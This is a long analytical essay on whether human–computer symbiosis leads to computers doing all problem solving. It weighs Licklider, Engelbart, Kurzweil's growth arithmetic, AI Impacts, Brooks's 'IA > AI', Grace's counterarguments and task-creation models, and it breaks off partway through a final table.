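# The argument from human–computer symbiosis to computer dominance of problem solving

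## The argument and where it comes from

According to the symbiosis argument, computers will eventually do all of the mental work they now share with people. The argument is based on the observations that people who work with computers solve more problems than people who work without them, and that the computer's share of the joint work keeps growing. The idea of a thinking partnership between people and computers goes back to around 1960.

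One compact statement of the argument comes from an online comment. A reader posted it on the website Boing Boing, in the discussion under *“The Road to Superintelligence,” meaty long-read on future of artificial intelligence*, which recommended Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015). Urban's essay, published on the blog Wait But Why on 22 January 2015, is the first half of a long popular essay on superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence far beyond the human level. By May, Muehlhauser (2015) judged in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* that the two halves were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject. The comment is very probably from early 2015, since Boing Boing presented the essay as new and the thread closed automatically after five days.

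The reader described a person and a computer as forming one "organism", superior to the unaided human mind, in which the computer's fraction of the problem-solving ability is rising. The comment ended with the remark that "no obvious barriers" keep computers from "eventually contributing 100% of the effort" on problems that matter to people. In steps:

1. A person with a computer solves more problems than a person alone.
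2. The fraction of the problem solving that the computer contributes is increasing.
3. Computers keep doubling in capability, and people do not.
4. No obvious barrier stops the computer's fraction from reaching 100 per cent.
5. So computers will eventually contribute all the effort.

Strictly, the reader stopped at step 4. Seeing no obstacle to an outcome falls short of predicting it, and even if computers could do everything, someone would still have to want them to. The comment points towards step 5, which is a stronger claim.

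### The steps one at a time

Step 1 compares a person who has a computer with the same person without one. Few would dispute it in general, but it does not consider the computer working alone, so it gives no evidence about whether the computer needs the person. People can also do longer sums with pencil and paper than without them, although pencil and paper cannot do sums on their own.

Step 2 is a trend in the computer share, the fraction of the joint problem solving that an observer credits to the computer. This fraction depends on what the observer counts, which might be hours, operations, hard decisions or the value of the result. One early reply in the thread was that "effort" is a human concept. This touches on a real difficulty, because the "100 per cent" in step 5 has no meaning until someone specifies what is being measured.

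Steps 1 and 2 can stay true for ever while step 5 is false. Suppose that, on some agreed measure, computers do 50 per cent of the work today, and that the gap between their share and 90 per cent halves every ten years. Their share rises to 70, 80, 85 and then 87.5 per cent. It grows every decade, and a person with a computer always beats a person without one, yet in a thousand years people still do more than a tenth of the work. Steps 1 and 2 are consistent with both this path and one that ends at 100 per cent, so the argument depends on the doubling of computers (step 3) and the absence of barriers (step 4) to rule this path out.

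Two readers in the thread objected to the doubling claim. One argued that a computer either is a Turing machine or it isn't. A Turing machine is the mathematician Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer, and every general-purpose computer can, given enough time and memory, carry out the same set of computations. On this view, a new machine does the old computations faster and more cheaply. The other reader made nearly the same objection without the theory, writing that more quantity "doesn't usually amount to new ways to process information". If a computer cannot do some part of a task, one twice as fast may not be able to do it either. Sometimes greater speed is enough, though, because a search that would have taken a century becomes practical on a fast enough machine, and for many purposes that is as good as a new ability.

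The other objection was that the doubling may not last. Several readers pointed out that growth that looks exponential at first usually follows an S-curve, which is steep in the middle and flattens when it reaches some natural limit. The usual reply, also made in the Boing Boing thread, is that when silicon chips stop shrinking, engineers can start a new curve by stacking chips in three dimensions, computing with light, or running many processors in parallel. Neither side had much evidence about the future, and the reader who expected new curves admitted that algorithms were improving more slowly than raw computing power. Even if growth does level off, it may do so far above human ability, as the speed of airliners did decades ago. The human part of the work is protected only if the curve flattens below the level that the work requires.

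Step 4 is the weakest in form because it rests on one reader's failure to see an obstacle. Others thought they saw some. One wrote that the hard part was describing the problem "in a way a computer can understand", and that building a better machine had never been the barrier. Another said that computers only ran logic that people had written for them, and wanted to see an AI build something by itself and then build it better. These remarks were about the computers of 2015, and such barriers last only until someone builds a computer that overcomes them. A different kind of reply was that people do not agree on which problems are important to people. Someone has to choose, and it is not clear that a faster or cleverer computer removes that need.

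### Symbiosis, augmentation and automation

The idea of person and computer as a single living partnership comes from the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). The paper begins with the fig tree, which is pollinated only by a small wasp whose larva lives and feeds in the ovary of the fig. The tree needs the wasp to reproduce, and the wasp needs the tree for food. Such a close union of two unlike organisms is called symbiosis, and Licklider hoped that brains and computers could be coupled tightly enough to think as no human brain ever had.

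Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two other arrangements. In what J. D. North called "mechanically extended man", the person supplies the initiative and direction, and the machinery extends the person's arm or eye. In the other, engineers had meant the system to run by itself, but human operators stayed on to do whatever had proved infeasible to automate. Licklider said North might call these systems "humanly extended machines", and he did not consider them symbiotic.

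Across the whole range from extended man through partnership to extended machine, a team of person and computer can outperform the person alone, and the computer's share of the work can rise. An observer who knew only that steps 1 and 2 were true therefore could not tell which arrangement was in place. A wasp that can feed itself no longer needs the fig tree, so if the comparison with the fig holds strictly, step 5 ends the symbiosis.

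Symbiosis is a partnership in which each side needs the other. Augmentation is a broader term for using a computer to increase what a person can do, with the person still part of the work. Automation means that a computer does a task from start to finish in place of a person. The same program can do both at different levels. For example, a spreadsheet automates addition, which is one task within the larger job it helps an accountant do.

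Licklider expected that people would "of course" set the goals, "at least in the early years". They would also formulate the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would handle very improbable situations, whose combined probability he thought was often much too large to neglect, and fill the gaps where the computer had no routine that applied. Computers would turn hypotheses into testable models, run simulations, transform data, plot graphs and do the clerical work between decisions, which took up most of the day in a small study Licklider made of his own working hours. He expected computers to do some diagnosis and pattern-matching too, but with "a clearly secondary status", a forecast that now looks wrong.

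Licklider meant the qualification. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of the functions that people then considered exclusively its own. As early evidence he cited Herbert Gelernter's program for proving theorems in plane geometry, which worked at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar errors. So he conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". He said he did this to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, and he did not derive the concession from any trend in the computer share. The concession is therefore weak support for step 5, even though it comes from the man who named human–computer symbiosis.

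Licklider was interested in the time before computers dominated problem solving, a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much problem solving of military significance until 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though Licklider allowed that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". The interim has already lasted longer than fifteen years, and the symbiosis argument is about whether it will ever end.

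Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, turned the partnership into a research programme. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions, including solutions to problems that had seemed insoluble. Engelbart gave the example of an architect working at a screen three feet across. The architect comes up with the layouts, and the computer, which Engelbart called the "clerk", shows what would follow from them. It draws the steep building site, shows the excavation as the architect enters it, and works out that one window will reflect the sun onto the roadway between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

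Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system made up of a person, their tools, and the language, methods and training the person needs to use them. He sorted the processes in this system by where they happen. Some take place entirely within the person, the tools carry out others "without human intervention", and the rest are composites of the two. Someone can plan and compose a short memo mentally before typing it, but even planning a long one involves paper and successive drafts. Engelbart called the process that organises all this the executive capability. It covers planning, as well as selecting and supervising the other processes.

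Under his scheme, step 5 claims more than a further rise in the computers' share of the effort. Computers can take over the typing, then the calculation, then the drafting, and their share will rise each time while a person keeps the executive work. For computers to contribute all the effort, they must take over the executive work too.

Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, accepted the term "intelligence amplification" for his goal, with the qualification that the whole system becomes more intelligent while native human intelligence stays the same. This fits the second half of step 3, that people do not double, but also complicates it, because people acquire methods, language and training, and someone who has learned to work with better tools may bring more to the next problem. Engelbart expected such gains to continue for a long time. If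 he was right, the human contribution can grow in absolute terms even while the computer's share rises.

### Most, all, and in charge

People often use the same words to mean that computers will do most of the work, that they will do all of it, or that they will be in charge. Evidence for one of these conclusions can be poor evidence for another.

Licklider's concession was only about "most". It would hold if computers did 99 per cent of the work, and a laboratory at that level might still be unable to finish anything without the 1 per cent done by people. Step 5 is the much stronger conclusion that computers will do all of the work. A natural test of it is to remove the people and see whether the result gets worse.

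Whoever chooses the problems, sets the limits and can stop the work is in charge, regardless of who does the work. One reader in the Boing Boing thread supposed that superintelligent machines might have no desires of their own, just as a laptop doesn't care whether someone turns it off. People could then hand over all the problem solving and still make the decisions. Another reader brought up Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which artificial Minds run nearly everything but occasionally ask people for help, so the computers are in charge although people still contribute. The original comment was only about effort on problems "important to humans", which seems to leave people deciding what is important. Whether they could keep that role after giving up all the rest is a separate question, and arguably a more serious one than who does the work.

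### The two positions

Some people think the human part will shrink as computers improve and eventually disappear. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil comes close to this view. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly forecast that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything any human can, though he expects people to merge with the machines by 2045. Others think people will keep a part, either because computers cannot take over some of the work or because a person adds something even to a stronger computer.

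The two sides can agree on steps 1 and 2 and on most of the history. They disagree about what the computer share measures, whether a share that keeps rising must reach 100 per cent or can level off below it, and whether a person still improves the result once the computer alone is better than the person alone. They also disagree about whether choosing the goal and judging the answer are part of solving a problem. This last disagreement may be partly verbal, because a computer that solves everything people ask of it has done all the work unless asking counts as part of the work.

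## The case that computers will end up doing all of it

The best-known version of the case rests on a difference in growth rates. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil argued that nonbiological intelligence doubles in capability every year while biological intelligence is "essentially fixed in capacity". He concluded that the nonbiological part would "predominate" in the 2030s, which adds a date to step 3 of the symbiosis argument.

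### A fixed part and a doubling part

Kurzweil also put a number on the fixed part. In a talk on uploading the brain, Kurzweil (2007) estimated that the whole human race performs about 10²⁶ calculations per second, and said that the figure would be the same in fifty years, because population growth would hardly change it. That is roughly ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ calculations per second each. Call this fixed amount H and the capacity of all computers C. If the two simply add up, then

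computer share = C / (C + H)

and each doubling of C moves the share as follows.

| C compared with H | Computer share |
|---|---|
| 1/128 (seven doublings before the two are equal) | 0.8% |
| 1/8 | 11.1% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 88.9% |
| 128 | 99.2% |
| 1,024 | 99.9% |
| about a billion (thirty doublings after) | 99.9999999% |

The computers' share is too small to notice for a long time, then rises from 1 to 99 per cent in a little over thirteen doublings. The last row matches Kurzweil's forecast that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote. Even then, people supply about a billionth of the total. Because H never falls to zero, the computers' share never reaches 100 per cent, so the formula supports Kurzweil's word, "predominate", but not "all". The formula also treats human and computer calculations as interchangeable,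 so it can't show whether the remaining human billionth is an indispensable part of the work.

In early 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second at its peak, so a rough present-day value for C is 3 × 10²², which makes the computer share about 0.03 per cent. Kurzweil had expected C to catch up with H in the 2020s, but if the stock keeps growing at its recent rate of 2.6 times a year, it will do so around 2034. He also mentioned estimates of the brain's capacity a hundred times lower than his own. On those estimates, the computer share is already about 3 per cent, and C would catch up with H in 2029.

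These dates deserve little weight. The count leaves out phones and ordinary computers, and nobody knows how many chip operations equal one of Kurzweil's calculations. A share of 0.03 per cent also seems much too low for systems that already solve research problems in mathematics. The number of operations is probably a poor measure of problem solving, and the formula is most useful for its shape.

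Kurzweil's view also differs from step 5 in that people keep doing the work, although they become mostly machine. He wrote of the nonbiological portion of "our" intelligence because he expected tiny devices in the brain to supply much of it.

### Replacement one domain at a time

The writer Tim Tyler expected that people would eventually have no part in problem solving. He started from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design even better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tyler argued that an explosion needs only an intelligent system that can improve itself, not Good's machine. He thought the "man-machine symbiosis" was already such a system. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers. Tyler wrote that machine elements are gradually replacing the "man" part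 in the design of machines.

Tyler's main example was programming. When he started, he wrote machine code for a computer with 32K of memory. The screen used most of it, and he spent much of his time squeezing programs into the rest. Later programming languages managed memory automatically, and other tools found errors, ran tests and rearranged code without changing what it did. Tyler expected that software would eventually turn specifications into code, which coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code now do on a large scale. He thought people would keep reviewing the code for a while, but less often as they came to trust it.

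Unlike Kurzweil's formula, this version can reach 100 per cent. Suppose a job consists of twenty tasks and computers take over one of them every two years. After forty years, people have no tasks left. The conclusion follows if computers can eventually do every task, and if people don't add new tasks faster than computers take over the old ones.

As evidence for the first condition, Tyler pointed out that machines had been beating people "an application domain at a time" for decades. The pattern is real, but the early domains may have come first because they were the easiest. Tyler himself thought that a machine of "roughly human-level" intelligence would probably be vastly better than people in some domains and vastly worse in others. If so, people could remain better in a few domains long after computers have surpassed them in most others.

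He also gave a reason to doubt that H is fixed. Networks of people design today's machines with help from other machines, and the technology that links people is improving too. A well-connected group can do more than it could a century ago, even if each person's brain is no better.

### Possibility and incentive

Tyler's process can run to the end only if computers can eventually enter every domain. The Boing Boing commenter said only that they could see no obvious barrier. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gave positive reasons. Its *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) defined superhuman AI as a set of AI systems that together perform at human level on virtually all tasks and substantially better on some. It concluded that people will very likely create such systems at some point.

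The argument begins with the human brain, which shows that the laws of physics allow an object with human-level intelligence. AI Impacts noticed that this doesn't prove one machine could do every job at the cost of one brain, because no single brain can do every job. The whole population of brains shows that many objects together can do every job at human cost, provided that the cost of each task is only the labour of the person who does it. This is enough for the symbiosis argument, which is about what computers can do together.

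AI Impacts also knew of no reason to think that brains are near the limit of possible intelligence. People are near the limit on a few tasks, such as playing noughts and crosses or choosing lunch from a menu, but not on most, and even on those few a machine might be faster or cheaper. Brains evolved under limits on energy use and on head size at birth, whereas a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, and engineers can copy a program far more easily than a brain. Speed and size don't help a machine that lacks a workable method, but they mean that a machine could probably run any method that works at all much faster than a person could.

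Something can be physically possible and still be impossible to build. AI Impacts gave the example of a waterfall in which every drop repeats what Niagara Falls did in the last ten minutes. Such a waterfall is possible, since it has just existed, but people may never be able to produce it again. People already produce human brains, but only by having children, and engineers can learn little from that about how to build anything else. AI Impacts thought that the Niagara problem didn't apply to AI, and this seems right, because engineers can build a machine to solve problems without reproducing any particular brain neuron by neuron. By 2022, systems could already recognise images and write human-like prose, which made it less likely that full human performance would need an entirely different and unreachable method.

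The rest of the argument is that people would have a financial incentive to build a system that could do most human work better or more cheaply. Its value would be on the scale of the world's labour market, and its makers could expect to keep a good part of that, as makers of other software do. AI Impacts called this step relatively uncertain, because social or legal consequences might cancel out the incentive.

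Since then companies have behaved as if the incentive were very strong. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (2026) that hundreds of major data centres were under construction. The companies building them believe that more computing power lets AI take on more human responsibilities, and that whoever has the most will earn the largest share of the profit. Economists and investors worried that spending was outpacing returns, as it did with the railways. A crash could delay the outcome by years, but it would not obviously remove the incentive to try again.

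These grounds make step 4 more credible. It now claims that computers able to do virtually all of the work are physically possible, probably buildable, and extremely valuable to whoever builds them. Two gaps remain between this claim and step 5. Such computers may be unable to do the rest of the work, and people may not give them all the work they can do. The incentive argument helps with the second gap, since anyone who can buy the same result for less has a reason to stop paying a person for it.

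### Upgrading people instead

Someone who accepts all this might still hope to maintain the human share by enhancing people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to AI research and development, doubt that this could work in time. Their *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* compares an enhanced human to a "cyborg horse" built with 1908 technology to compete with Ford's Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but engineers will build the racing car long before the horse.

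Their more specific argument is about brain–computer interfaces. A device that put information straight into the brain would have to work better than a screen, and the visual cortex is already good at absorbing words from a screen. To do better, the device would have to connect correctly with a person's existing thoughts and skills, in a "data format" that scientists are far from decoding. If they made progress, AI researchers might use the half-understood results before biologists could finish decoding it. Even if someone learned to run ten computers by thought, an AI might run a million of them ten thousand times faster.

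Enhancing people would allow H in the formula to grow. Suppose computers double in capacity every year and enhanced people double in capacity every ten years, which would be a great success by present standards. The ratio of C to H would then double about every thirteen months, instead of every twelve if H were fixed. Enhancement preserves the human share only if H grows about as fast as C, and no enhancement in prospect comes close to that rate.

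The horse comparison is about a race, however. It shows only that an enhanced person would lose to a superintelligence, not that the person could add nothing to its work. Yudkowsky and Soares also limited their claim to "unrestrained" AI progress. They support enhancing people anyway, because they hope smarter people could help find a way out of the danger they see in AI.

### Whether the growth will last

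All of this assumes that C keeps growing. Those who expect it to level off in an S-curve can point to past extrapolations that failed. One reader in the Boing Boing thread recalled a 1954 essay in which the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein extrapolated the speed of travel and concluded that people would travel faster than light by the early 2000s.

Kurzweil accepted that each technology has its limit, but argued that the pressure to find another grows as that limit approaches. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, then switched to transistors. He counted the shrinking of transistors on a chip as the fifth such technology and expected three-dimensional molecular computing to be the sixth. He put the physical limit for a two-pound computer at 10⁴² calculations per second, which is ten million billion times his figure for the whole human race. That limit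 is too high to support the hope that growth in computing power will level off in time, although money, electricity and factory space will run short well before computers reach it.

The computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing more slowly than it was in 2023, but still very fast. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimated the computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter. This quarterly figure has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's new chips, it grew about six times a year, doubling every four or five months. Epoch AI, which published the estimate in October 2026, found some signs of a further slowdown since 2024. These were not statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

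Another Epoch estimate, published in November, is higher. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated how much work the world's AI chips could do running AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. This capacity grew 4.6 times in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. The difference comes from how the chips handle memory and pass data to each other, which matters a great deal when an agent has to keep a long history in memory. The technology site iXBT reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that one recent Nvidia chip, the GB300, has eight times the agent capacity of the older H200. These figures are calculated, and in a check with one real model the GB300 reached only about half the predicted figure.

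Epoch expects this growth to slow as well. Nvidia's next chip should multiply agent capacity per chip by about 2.2, after a step that multiplied it by eight. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives a more general reason to expect a slowdown. The AI boom began with slack that could be used up only once: factories that already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, vast amounts of digital text, and office work that was already done on computers. The essay may overstate how much growth this slack allowed. It puts the increase in the world's AI computing capacity since the start of 2022 at 1,000 times, while the growth rate in Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, about 3.3 times a year, implies an increase of 100 to 200 times.

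The sceptics are right that the steepest part of the curve may be over, but the computer share in Kurzweil's formula keeps rising as long as C grows at all and H doesn't. Suppose that the doubling stops when C has just drawn level with H, and computers then add a fixed amount H each year. The computer share still reaches 91 per cent after nine years and 99 per cent after ninety-nine, compared with seven years to pass 99 per cent if the doubling had continued. A slowdown of this kind delays the outcome by decades but doesn't change it.

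### Whether more computing is only more of the same

The objection that doubling adds only quantity is more serious for a claim about all problem solving. Kurzweil answered it with chess. Around 2006 the program Deep Fritz, running on a few personal computers, examined about four million positions a second, the same as the supercomputer Deep Thought in 1988, yet its rating was 400 points higher. It also matched Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with about 1 per cent of the hardware. The difference came from software that had become better at deciding which lines of play to stop exploring. The example shows that methods improve along with machines, though chess is a closed game with fixed rules, where progress is unusually easy to measure.

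Broader evidence now comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests of AI into a single score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, with the change coming in April 2024. That was roughly when AI companies turned to models that reason at length before answering, and to training by trial and error. The growth of computing slowed down at about the same time, so the faster progress is hard to explain by more computing alone. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

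But test scores may overstate what AI can do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, pointed out that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with answers that a program can check. He compared well-known forecasts with figures from inside OpenAI and Google and found that AI could complete much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts implied, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026. Naam accepts that the systems are improving, but he disputes the pace and the idea that a trend in test scores applies directly to real work.

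### Claims that a barrier exists

Some people hold that no amount of computing or improvement in method will be enough for computers to do all problem solving. An old argument for this, associated with the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic has a true sentence that it cannot prove. The argument is that people can see that the sentence is true, so people are not formal systems. Its weak point is the assumption that people can always see this. Knowing that the sentence is true requires knowing that the system is consistent, and for a complicated system nobody may know that.

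The computer scientist Peter Denning has recently argued that the barrier is tacit knowledge, meaning what people know but cannot put into words. SciTechDaily's *Why AI May Never Reach Human Intelligence* describes his example of a violinist who plays beautifully but cannot tell a pupil how. Denning also cites Cyc, a project that spent forty years collecting 25 million common-sense facts without producing an expert. Cyc is good evidence that people can't write common sense down, but weaker evidence against today's systems, which learn from examples instead. Denning thinks these systems can't learn tacit knowledge either. But a program that recognises faces has learned a skill that its programmers could not have described, so programs can learn at least some tacit knowledge.

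Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith made the most ambitious claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), arguing that an AI equal to human intelligence is mathematically impossible. A reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, searching for the best book-length technical case against imminent, world-ending AI, chose theirs. The brain is a complex dynamic system, like the weather. Mathematicians usually cannot solve the equations of such systems exactly, and an approximate solution soon goes wrong because a tiny difference at the start grows into a large one. Landgrebe and Smith concluded that no computer can model the brain well enough to do what it does, or model the complex systems that people cope with every day. Smith said in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the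 world* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take "a revolution in mathematics" greater than the invention of calculus.

In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024) granted for the sake of argument that computers cannot model some complex systems accurately, but still thought the conclusion failed. Simon asked what it means for people to "cope" with such systems. If it means doing as well as someone with an accurate model would, people don't cope, since storms and stock market crashes still catch them unprepared. If it means something less, such as getting by with rough guesses and quick corrections, computers may be able to do that too. Simon made a similar reply about copying the brain. A simulation can produce realistic weather even though nobody can predict the weather on a given day next year. In the same way, a computer might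 run a human kind of mind without predicting what any particular person will do.

A shorter reply to the symbiosis argument is that computers don't have to work as brains do to take over what brains do. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov at chess without modelling how he thought.

Elon Musk said in 2020 that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. The university's announcement of Landgrebe and Smith's book contrasted it with that remark, and Landgrebe and Smith were right about the date. Their view of conversation has held up less well. According to a description of the second edition, one of the book's central questions is why dealings with AI, such as talking to a bank's computers on the telephone, are still so unsatisfactory. But ChatGPT came out a few months after the first edition, and people now hold long and useful conversations with such systems on almost any subject.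 Landgrebe and Smith kept their core argument in the second edition, published in 2025, and also applied it to large language models. Satariano and colleagues reported that in May 2026 an AI solved a mathematical problem that had stumped experts for 80 years. This does not directly refute Landgrebe and Smith, since a mathematical problem is not a complex system like the weather, but it does mean that computers can do a great deal of difficult intellectual work even if Landgrebe and Smith's barrier exists.

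## The case that people will keep a part

People may keep a part in problem solving even if no task is permanently beyond computers. A person might still improve on the computer's answer, keep up by using the same computers, go on finding new problems, or direct the work instead of doing it. These possibilities make a better case than supposed limits on what computers can do, because one impressive machine is not enough to refute them, but each has a serious weakness.

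### A mind and a machine against a machine

The computer scientist Fred Brooks thought that a person would always improve the result. Brooks (1996), in *The Computer Scientist as Toolsmith II*, put his view as

IA > AI

where IA means systems that amplify a person's intelligence and AI means systems that imitate it. "At any given level of available systems technology", Brooks argued, a machine and a mind can beat a mind-imitating machine working alone. He expected that a computer might one day beat the world chess champion. When it did, he wanted to see the champion play it with the help of a powerful chess tool, and he said he would bet on the champion.

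Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary, but Brooks's inequality has no time limit. As the technology improves, the person's tool improves along with the AI, so the person always adds to what the computer can do alone.

Some of Brooks's evidence is now out of date. He cited poor speech and handwriting recognition, but ordinary phones now do both well. He also cited expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as rules and became extremely hard to maintain at around 2,500 to 3,000 rules. AI researchers who had once promised giant brains were by then offering a "pilot's assistant" or a "drilling advisor". But the inequality depends on the person having something to add, not on AI being poor.

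Engelbart gave a reason to think that people would keep contributing. In *Program On Human Effectiveness* (1961), he planned to find whatever was limiting a person's effectiveness at each stage of progress, and then to raise that limit. In a 1962 report he imagined a writing machine with a stylus that copied any printed line it passed over. The machine would save typing, but he expected a larger gain later, when writers changed how they worked. Someone who could easily rearrange old drafts could start by writing down thoughts in any order, and could follow more complicated trains of thought without losing track. He also wanted four to six programmers to build tools for their own programming, so that each improvement would help them make the next.

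However, this supports only step 1 of the symbiosis argument, because Engelbart was comparing people with good tools to people with worse ones. His loop, in which tools help make better tools, can also run with less and less human work, which is roughly what Tyler predicted.

Brooks did compare the team with the computer alone. Because the person can always accept the computer's answer, the team can do at least as well as the computer, and better if the person ever knows better. But this requires the person to know when to accept the answer. Suppose a computer gets 95 cases out of 100 right, and an inspector overrules it on ten, correcting four wrong answers and spoiling six right ones. The team gets 95 + 4 − 6 = 93 cases right, although the inspector caught four of the computer's five mistakes. The marginal human contribution, which is the team's result minus the computer's result alone,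 is −2.

Better computers make the inspector's job harder. If the computer gets 999 cases out of 1,000 right, someone who overrules it in ten of them corrects at most one mistake and spoils at least nine good answers. Someone who never overrules it adds nothing. So IA beats AI only if people overrule the computer mainly when they are more likely than it is to be right, and those cases become rarer as computers improve.

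Brooks knew that joining a person to a machine was difficult. He considered getting information from the machine into the user's head to be the central task of computer graphics, and his laboratory found that chemists could fit molecules together up to twice as fast with controls that let them feel forces. A good display may also help people notice when a computer has gone wrong, but it can't help much if the computer contains more knowledge about the problem than they have.

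### People with equally good tools

Katja Grace of AI Impacts made a more modest claim, which doesn't require the person to beat the computer. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) looked for gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence. She thought one gap was that "human level" changes over time. People who imagine AI overtaking humanity tend to picture humanity as it is now, but by then people will have better tools. An AI agent that made art by itself would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022, who could use the new image generators.

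A tool, unlike an agent, does only a piece of the thinking on request, and a person decides what to ask for and what to do with the answer. Grace listed three advantages that agents might still have over people with tools:

1. There may be no tool as good as the agent. This would happen if, for example, nobody could train a system that capable without producing an agent.
2. An agent works from the final goal throughout, so each choice along the way can suit that goal. A tool that does one part of a larger job has no information about the rest.
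3. People use abilities in their own heads more smoothly than they use tools. Someone who can multiply quickly without a calculator does so more often than someone who has to get one out, and an agent has all its abilities built in.

Grace was unsure how much the lack of equivalent tools, or of a shared goal, would matter. She thought smoothness would matter mostly for quick, unimportant tasks. Someone good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone making a large financial decision can take the trouble to get out a calculator. She therefore found it conceivable that people with tools would be nearly as good as agents at large tasks such as advanced science.

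This assumes that large tasks stay slow. If a decision takes a week of analysis, an hour spent reading the results and choosing the next step is a small part of the total time. If a computer cuts the week to five minutes, that hour becomes 92 per cent of the total. As tools get faster, smoothness therefore becomes more valuable on large tasks as well as small ones.

Grace argued that a small gap between people and AI puts less pressure on people to hand over their work, so they would lose control more slowly and could prevent the loss more easily, for instance by subsidising human involvement. She said explicitly that she wasn't arguing that people might be better than AI. She also thought that employers would avoid agents whose values they had no good way to check. Where trust matters, a person with tools might keep the job despite being somewhat worse at it. This mainly delays step 5, because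 an employer who learns to trust the agent has no further reason to accept the worse result.

*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) objected to considering only a slightly superhuman AI. It expected people to keep building more capable systems, partly because some goals, such as preventing all disease, are very difficult, and partly because competition makes easier goals difficult. For example, if a political party uses a powerful AI to place its advertisements, its opponent will want a more powerful one. A nearly even comparison at one level of capability is therefore weak evidence about higher levels.

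Jenner and Treutlein also did not think that keeping a person involved made much difference. Where an AI only suggests plans and people carry them out, Jenner and Treutlein treat the two together as one system pursuing a goal, and apply their argument to that system. This resembles the Boing Boing reader's "organism", and it is a good reply wherever people cannot judge the plans they carry out. Someone who plays every move that a chess program suggests is a person using a tool, but the program chooses all the moves. The tools in Grace's comparison keep people competitive by doing more and more of the work, so her argument could be right even if the computer share kept rising towards 100 per cent.

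### New problems for people to work on

Tyler's process may never finish if new tasks keep arriving, and the computer scientist Ian Foster saw no sign that science was running out of tasks. In *Human-Machine Symbiosis, 50 Years On*, Foster (2007) returned to Licklider's study of his own working hours, several of which had once gone to making six sets of speech measurements comparable. By 2007 a computer could process them in seconds, but a scientist would probably still struggle with incompatible formats, and might have six million objects instead of six.

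The same thing had happened in biology. DNA microarrays let a researcher make tens of thousands of measurements in the time it once took to make one. The researcher still had to set up the experiments, store the data and analyse the results, and perhaps spent as many hours a day on mechanical work as before. Foster concluded that the number of operations left to automate was large and "perhaps unbounded". He meant to encourage more automation, but his conclusion also suggests that people won't run out of things to do.

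Economists have studied the same process in the labour market. In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo modelled an economy in which machines take over old tasks while new tasks appear at which people have the advantage. When automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, labour becomes cheaper, which discourages further automation and encourages firms to create new tasks for people. The two processes can therefore stay in balance. In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had a kind of job that did not exist in 1940.

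A simpler model is enough to show how people could keep a fixed share. Let T be the total number of tasks and P the number that people do. Suppose that T grows at a rate g, that every new task starts with people, and that computers take over people's tasks at a rate a. Then

dP/dt = gT − aP

and the human fraction, f = P/T, changes at the rate

df/dt = g − (g + a)f

which is zero when

f = g / (g + a)

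If tasks grow by 2 per cent a year and computers take over 8 per cent of people's tasks a year, the human fraction settles at 2/(2 + 8), or 20 per cent. The model gives these figures for a start of 1,000 tasks, all done by people.

| Years | All tasks | People's tasks | Human fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
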